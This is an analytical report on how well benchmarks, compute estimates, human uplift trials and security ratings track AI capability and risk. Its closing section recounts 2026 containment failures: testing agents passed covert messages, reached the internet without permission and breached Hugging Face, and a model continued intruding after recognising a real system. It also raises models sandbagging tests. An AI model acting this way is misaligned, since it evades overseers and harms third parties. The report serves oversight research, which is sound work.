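Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation for 20 days (1,728,000 seconds), and each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total would be 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the first example. It would be 5.2 × 10²⁴ at 30 per cent utilisation and 8.6 × 10²⁴ at 50 per cent. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since that avoids guessing the utilisation.

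Both methods need facts that developers increasingly withhold, and the estimates are much less accurate without them. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a factor of 31 is about two and a half years of growth.

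When even rough facts about hardware are missing, Epoch AI uses a third method, which estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to each benchmark using models whose compute and scores are both known, then reads off how much compute a model with a given score would probably have needed. The resulting compute figure is largely a benchmark score in different units, so a tracker that lists both mostly reports the same information twice. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude such figures when they study how compute relates to scores, and its database has a field for filtering them out. People who copy only the compute figure into another tracker could easily miss that it was derived from benchmark scores.

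### Where compute stops predicting scores

Compute should predict capability well within a family of models that share data and training methods. Ho and colleagues expect capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and they fitted such lines to three generations of Meta's Llama models. On average, ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.39 units, compared with a gap of 0.88 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

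Across model families and years, the link between benchmark scores and compute is weaker because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. A developer that kept its compute constant would therefore gain about 0.3 units a year, more than it would get from a fivefold increase in compute with no better methods. These numbers are very uncertain. Estimates from the Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the highest figures but see no strong reason to exclude them.

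Epoch AI has said that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4.5's at 2.09. Using training compute as a stand-in for capability would therefore probably rank OpenAI's two models in the wrong order. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, as was every model that advanced the frontier of the index between October 2024 and the study's publication.

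The relationship between compute and scores has also become harder to check. Epoch AI said when it launched the index that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Public estimates appear to be missing for the closed frontier models of 2026. The overlap between compute and scores is therefore clearest for older and open models, which are already well documented. For the models that governments worry about most, a tracker often has no compute figure, or one too rough to check a score against.

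### What overlapping tests are good for

Duplicate tests are worth the money only because many tests contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit that found errors in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its own benchmark of difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. An organisation that relied only on the old version would have understated what models could do.

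It is less clear that overlap reveals such errors. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that SWE-bench Verified fitted their statistical model poorly, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring higher than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash lower. They took this, perhaps rightly, as a sign that Anthropic had concentrated on coding. Disagreement between benchmarks shows where to look, but someone still has to read the questions to find out whether the cause is a faulty test or a specialised model. An error that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the rankings unchanged, so no correlation would reveal it.

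Overlap also gives some protection against selective reporting by developers. To counter it, Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which include unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. This only works if the independent tests cover roughly the same abilities as the developers' own, so it requires deliberate duplication.

Benchmarks that usually agree are most useful when they diverge. In 2026, results on hacking tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute rose above their earlier trend, while the general index rose at about its usual rate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined those results with other cyber benchmarks, about fifteen in all, into a separate index. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's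 GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The general index could hardly have shown this jump, because it does not include many of the cyber benchmarks.

Before this analysis, some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. This was reasonable, because some of the evaluations had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests. The difference became clear only with newer and harder benchmarks.

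The fifteen benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI found no benchmark that could still distinguish the best models at discovering weaknesses in source code, so it had to use other evidence. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview became available to selected companies. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the rise may reflect greater spending rather than greater skill. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, learned of one minor flaw from Mythos Preview and saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Counts from real use were more informative about discovering weaknesses than any available benchmark, but much harder to interpret.

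### A scale without a natural unit

Another objection to pooled scores is that they have no natural unit. The meaning of ten points on a benchmark index depends on the choice of tests and the formula that combines them, whereas an hour or a dollar means the same anywhere on its scale. Epoch AI agrees that an absolute value on its index is meaningless by itself, but maintains that comparisons between models are meaningful and that, in theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

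The last of these claims is the weakest. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If three models released a year apart scored 140, 150 and 160, progress on the index would be steady. At that rate, if the first model could complete tasks that take a person one hour, the second could manage four hours and the third sixteen, so progress measured in hours would be speeding up sharply. Changing the scale without changing the models' order could turn a straight line into a curve.

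This objection does not apply to several of the questions in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, which makes a case for benchmarks but does not reply to the objection directly. One question is whether AI can learn on the fly. Epoch AI tests this by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement with practice. Readers can understand that result without a natural unit. The same is true of whether open models trail closed ones by more in some fields than in others, at least when the gap is expressed in months.

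Epoch AI also considers the index very useful for detecting whether progress has accelerated, and the unit does matter for that purpose. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, given moderate noise. But when the simulation contained no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. When they applied the method to real models, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. METR's time horizon had shown a similar change, with its doubling time falling from seven months to four. This makes it less likely that the acceleration was an artefact of one scale, although both measures come from tests and treat each doubling of task length as an equal step.

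Epoch AI wants to connect the index to something outside the tests, and suggests that a point at the frontier might correspond to a certain amount of revenue. Adding more benchmarks or improving the formula that combines them could not establish that correspondence.

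## Trials with people compared with automatically graded scores

Researchers can check how well a benchmark score reflects ability outside the test by measuring the same ability in trials with people. In biology, software and AI research, the two results have often differed, and the automatic score has usually been more impressive.

In an uplift trial, people do the work using a model, which shows whether they can turn its ability into results. In a grading study, an AI system works alone and people judge its output, which shows whether the automatic grading overlooked anything important. A model could do well in a grading study and still be little help in a trial, for instance if its users didn't know what to ask it.

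### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of difficult questions written by experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives scores of about 22 per cent for human experts, 35 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) and 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026). On this evidence, models have outscored human experts since at least early 2025.

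Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether mid-2025 language models help beginners in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had mostly been very small or very short. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 hours in total, which is more than ten years of full-time work for one person.

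The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

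The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI managed this (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the comparison can't rule out a large effect in either direction. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

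Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, there is an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at least a little, and a threefold improvement is unlikely. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because the team chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

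The trial also revealed things that a written test could not have. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the others, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team monitored. But models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

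Informed people did not predict these results. The team planned for success rates of 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 27 and 12 per cent. If specialists who know the benchmark scores can be this far off, a tracker can't replace the trial with their predictions.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the scores and the trial. Benchmark questions are written in experts' language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped. However, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. More training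 might have narrowed it, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

The trial also cannot show whether a beginner could complete a whole project, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately. The result is an average over people who were not trying to cause harm, and a determined person might try for longer than eight weeks.

### A product of many stages

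Anterola and colleagues explain why good written answers may do little for a whole project. If a project has k stages and fails when any one of them fails, its chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing all the earlier ones. Imagine a project with an 80 per cent chance of success at planning and a 5 per cent chance in the laboratory, for 4 per cent overall. An AI that made planning certain to succeed would raise the total to only 5 per cent. One that doubled the chance in the laboratory would raise it to 8 per cent. Written tests mostly cover planning and knowledge, where beginners may already have most of what they need.

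Anterola and colleagues add that this reassurance could be temporary. Laboratory robots and better design software may turn manual steps into ones that AI can do, and a single small number overstates how much of an obstacle a stage is when there are several routes through it.

Newer results come from companies' own trials. Anthropic measured how much its models raised people's scores on written laboratory protocols, and Anterola and colleagues compared the results with scores on the virology test.

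| Model | Virology test | Anthropic's uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 35% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |

The test score rose with each model, but uplift apparently did not. This is weak evidence that the trials add information, because they were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. The change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could be noise, and outsiders can't repeat the trials to check. A model that recognised the trial as a test might also have held back.

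For models from April 2026, Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI called GPT-5.5's biological uplift "modest". Anthropic found no plan made with Claude Mythos Preview that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. Both companies were judging their own products, and they assessed plans more than laboratory work. Their findings suggest that the gap between knowledge and practical results still existed in spring 2026, but don't measure its size.

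### Developers with and without AI

The best-known trial in software ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to make them faster, according to Fortune. They worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Yet the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help, as METR (2026) later pointed out in a study of how people judge AI's code.

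METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues report that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the original developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the original developers and from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but they call their data only very weak evidence of how much.

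The trial broke down because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If AI saves a developer 10 per cent of the time on seven tasks and 60 per cent on three others of the same length, the average saving is 25 per cent. But if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10 per cent. One participant finished none of the tasks for which he was denied AI. Others worked on something else while several AI agents ran at once, so they could hardly say how long any one task had taken.

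Money was part of the problem, because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Higher pay might bring back some people and tasks. But unlike the costs that critics of trackers usually have in mind, the loss of people and tasks grows as AI becomes more useful, so the trial gets harder to run as the effect it measures gets larger. The loss also lowers the estimated speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, raises the overall estimate from 6 to 20 per cent after trying to allow for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speed-ups, so the 20 per cent figure indicates how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

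The 2025 trial may have had a milder form of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he held back important or daunting tasks, and large, open-ended ones that were awkward to describe.

Other randomised trials found clear gains. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three company trials with 4,867 developers in total. Those with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. METR's participants were experienced and knew their projects well, which may explain part of the difference. The assistant in the company trials only suggested code completions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that do whole tasks. Exame notes that a count of completed tasks doesn't measure their quality.

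There is therefore no single uplift figure for software that a tracker could place beside a benchmark score. For each figure, the tracker would have to specify who was working, on what and with which tool.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Automatic grading explains part of the gap between coding benchmarks and developers' experience. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects in the first developer trial. It passed the projects' automated tests 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed, and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

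All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of them, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch. The test score overstated what the agent could finish alone. But if METR's rough estimate is right, a solution that nobody would accept unchanged could still save a developer time, which a rate of zero doesn't reflect.

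METR's 2026 study is larger and uses better judges. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted. They approved only 68 per cent. METR divided AI's approval rate by this figure, so an approval rate of 34 per cent would become an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, AI's scores from maintainers were still 24 percentage points lower on average than its scores from the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

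The gap between test results and maintainers' approval varies by model, so a tracker can't correct for it by applying the same discount to every benchmark score. Many more of Claude Opus 4's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but maintainers approved hardly any more of them. Most of the improvement was in code that now worked but that maintainers still rejected for poor quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did. Readers can therefore use human grading to compare models as well as to judge their general level.

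The gap may be growing, but this is less certain. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depends on which models METR includes. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR says that better instructions might solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what AI can do. OpenAI warns that some automated tests are also too strict, because they check for one particular solution and reject others that work. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests. It found an exception in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but 27 issues are too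 few to establish how often such exceptions occur.

### More code without as much more software

Maintainers' objections matter to companies because somebody has to read the code AI writes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

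UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after firms introduced AI agents, they produced 30 per cent more lines of code and made 23 per cent more requests to add code to a project, but there was no statistically significant change in how many planned tasks and features they completed. The average time from request to acceptance rose by 49 per cent, and the share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

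Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The 180 per cent figure is a maximum, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate how much of the gain in coding is typically lost before release. A 30 per cent rise in releases would still be a large effect.

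These studies cover far more people than METR's trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. But nobody randomly chose which firms or developers would use AI, and firms that adopted agents early may have been changing in other ways as well. Counts of completed tasks and releases also don't measure quality, so a firm that used AI to make each feature more reliable could appear to have gained nothing.

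Even among these records of real work, the easiest quantity to count, lines of code, gave the more flattering impression of AI.

### Research without an answer key

In AI research, agents do best where there is a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including training a small language model more efficiently. Much research has no such number, because the researcher first has to decide what to test and what would count as an answer.

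Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agents could not have found the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

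The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

The run records help explain the failures. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about the engineering beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The study showed that this pessimism about engineering was misplaced, as was optimism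 about research.

Two papers can't show how often agents would fail at other questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original set-up is a less likely explanation. Nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving known metrics. If it depends mostly on improving known metrics, the automatic scores may be the better guide to how fast AI could speed up its own development.

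Other human reviewers have been more favourable, and a 2025 conference accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi into its main programme, though people helped prepare the manuscript. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A human judgement is worth its extra cost only if the judge has the knowledge and time to find what a program would miss.

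Automatic reviewers might eventually make this kind of grading cheap. The agents in the study could get reviews from AI tools, and these reviews raised many of the same objections as the authors did. But one tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others rejected. Because both final papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter tools would accept a good one.

### Old trials and new scores

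There is a serious case against relying on trials. They are slow and usually small, and the models in them may be obsolete before anyone reads the results. The developer who described his part in METR's 2025 trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. The laboratory trial started in June 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR's measurements suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, which would mean it grew almost fourfold in that time. AI's help with laboratory work may not improve as fast. But a government that concluded from the result that AI doesn't help beginners might be more misled than if it had used a current benchmark score, because the trial tested old models and could easily have missed a real effect.

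Trials that find no effect go out of date sooner than trials that find a large one. If a trial finds that a model substantially helps beginners, newer models without safeguards will probably help at least as much, so the warning remains useful for years. A trial that finds no effect is reassuring only about models like the ones it tested, and only if it was large enough to detect a worrying effect.

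Low benchmark scores are more informative about danger than high ones. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it, provided that the evaluators tried properly to get good answers and the model wasn't hiding its ability. A high score doesn't show whether a beginner could use the knowledge. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level results on the virology test as a precondition for concern, and would want evidence of uplift at the difficult practical stages before saying that a model had crossed their proposed threshold.

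A recent trial with similar users and tasks should count for more than any benchmark in judging how much AI helps people now. The benchmark is often the better guide to whether to run another trial, because evaluators can have a score soon after a model's release. A large jump in the score since the last trial is a reason to distrust that trial's result, but evaluators can't use the jump to calculate a new result, because a single trial can't show how much uplift comes with each extra point on the benchmark.

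Some human measurements are quick. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days, and most of the remaining work was careful grading. Surveys are faster still. METR (2026) ran one on developers' use of AI and considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but warns that people struggle to accurately answer complicated questions about quantities, such as how much longer their work would have taken without AI.

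METR has also tried a quicker kind of trial in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant eight hours to make the same program for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI.

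The result is from a pilot with a single task, and it compares two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5 times as fast at this job as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast, but the pilot didn't measure the speedup from Opus 4.6. The job also has an outcome that a computer can time, so it leaves out the kind of judgement that the research agents lacked. Repeating the pilot with each new model would still give a tracker a regular measurement of how much more people can do with the latest AI, which neither an old trial nor a benchmark provides.

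## Evidence on laboratory security: ratings, audits and incident reports

Keeping intruders out of an AI company and keeping its own agents contained are different problems. An intruder who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the company's safeguards. Unlike an intruder, an agent starts inside the company with permission to run code, so measures that protect the weights from theft may do little to contain it. An escaped agent can still do much the same damage as a thief. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

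### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, contains the best-known scale for protection against theft. Its five security levels are defined by the attackers that a company can probably keep out. The report also lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. For each one, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues judged which attackers could use it, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states.

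*Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a company at security level 1 can stop only amateurs, while a company at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes level 5 as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

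One way to find out which level a company has reached is for an auditor to check whether it has the security measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend for each level. This would show that the measures exist but not that they work. The other way is a penetration test, in which a company pays skilled people to attack it. A test at level 3 would need a team as good as a criminal gang, with help from an insider, while a test at level 5 would need something like a leading intelligence agency, which a private auditor could hardly supply.

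Even a reassuring test result leaves a lot of doubt. If ten independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate ten attacks in a row will fail about once in twenty times. An attacker also needs only one of the 38 routes to work. If each route has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or 32 per cent. An auditor who tested a few routes thoroughly and found them almost completely secure could therefore badly misjudge the company's overall security.

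The speaker in *Security* notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, where an inspection of the data centre would miss them. Know-how is even harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to the techniques that make models better, and lists 44 ways to steal them. An employee can reveal some of the techniques for improving models in a short conversation, so trying to copy a file is not enough to test how well they are protected.

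The levels describe human attackers, so a high level wouldn't by itself show that a company could contain its own agents.

### Ratings of published documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, rated what 12 developers had written about managing catastrophic risks. Some of its criteria cover containment, its term for controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Amazon scored highest on these measures, at 74 per cent, with nearly three pages on its security that included the names of its encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49 per cent, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40 per cent each. xAI, which stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", scored 0.

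Encryption protects stored weights from theft, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using an internet connection left open by mistake. Amazon's high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well the company contains agents.

SaferAI also scored how clearly each company states the security it needs. Google DeepMind got 75 per cent, partly for linking its models' capabilities to RAND's levels. Readers can see which level the company recommends but not whether it has reached it. G42, an AI company, got the top mark of 90 per cent; SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to verify their containment measures. Both got just 25 per cent for this, because Anthropic had not made its planned audits mandatory and OpenAI gave no details for its most dangerous class of model.

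All of these scores are for documents. SaferAI acknowledges that a company with strong defences and a thin document could score below one with weaker defences and a detailed document, and that companies may not do what they promise. Documents are easier to score than defences, but SaferAI's researchers still had to read more than 100 pages, score 780 combinations of company and criterion, and write over 100,000 words to explain the scores. They say that judging the quality of a company's processes would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform. Lack of access to this information was the main obstacle to a better rating, and more reading would not have removed it.

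The Future of Life Institute had the same difficulty with its summer 2026 index. None of its 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights, because companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting them. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. It openly admits this substitution, which is an example of the streetlight effect.

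One of the institute's indicators does concern containment. It covers whether companies monitor and control their models during internal use. But the reviewers graded whole domains, so this indicator has no published score of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest grade in its domain, existential safety, which was a D+. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but it took its safety framework indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, so the two ratings are not fully independent.

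### Assessments from inside the companies

Outsiders have occasionally had more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR tested unreleased models and saw non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates without human knowledge.

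METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The survey was not about security, though staff would be a useful source on it because they know whether colleagues share passwords or ignore alerts.

Companies also test their own defences. OpenAI says it is investing in continuous tests of its research systems against simulated attacks. If it published how many attacks succeeded, outsiders would have a measurement of its defences instead of a description, although OpenAI would still choose the attacks.

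### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

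OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the security team repaired an outage the agents had caused and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, about eight weeks after the first signs.

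OpenAI already used software to monitor agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them connected. Neither of the two organisations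 that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the access.

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. A tracker that published this rate would make containment look nearly perfect, but in one of those six runs the model released harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. When failures are rare and serious, a count with a short description of each failure is more useful than a rate.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The evidence partly supports this, since the models had false information and the newest one stopped when it realised that its target was real. But an older model continued after recognising that it was in a real system. Whichever kind of failure it was, Anthropic did not contain its agents in these incidents.

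Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The staff time and computing involved are not public, but a two-day search can't have been too expensive for a company of this size. Nobody had published the number of incidents before July mainly because nobody had looked for them. Anthropic didn't know the number, so it can't have been keeping it secret. A disclosure rule can produce a number that a company has never calculated only if it also requires the company to calculate it.

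Developers that search hardest for security incidents will tend to report more of them, as happened with places that searched hardest for COVID-19 deaths, so the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show that their security is the worst. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests, Axios reports, and other developers may have had similar incidents without noticing or announcing them.

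### What the trackers had shown beforehand

Incident databases could not have given warning, because they depend on disclosure. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's announcement. The other sources used evidence that predates the Hugging Face breach.

| Source | What it showed | What it left out |
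|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models were getting better at hacking | Whether developers could contain them |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | How fully companies described their security | Whether their security worked |
| Future of Life Institute | Grades for testing, frameworks and internal controls | A separate score for security |
| METR | Agents plausibly could, and might, operate without human knowledge | How often containment failed |

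METR's assessment came closest to giving a good warning. It covered agents acting without human knowledge inside four named companies, and OpenAI's agents did so a few months later. But METR concluded only that this was plausible, and one success doesn't show that such assessments usually give good warnings.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its use of external testers. The breach then occurred during an evaluation. The indicators covered whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, but not whether it runs the tests safely. The institute did advise OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it uses them widely. This was good advice, although the agents in July were taking a test rather than doing everyday work.

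Epoch AI wrote in August that cybersecurity benchmarks "arguably were already ringing alarm bells" before the breach. This is fair in OpenAI's case, because its agents found and combined previously unknown weaknesses, and benchmarks had shown for months that models were improving at this. Those scores were a reason to ask how developers were containing the models.

The argument is less convincing for the Anthropic incidents. Anthropic's models got in by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords, and used no complex vulnerabilities. The open internet connection mattered more than any recent gain in skill, and a benchmark of the model can't measure whether a connection is open.

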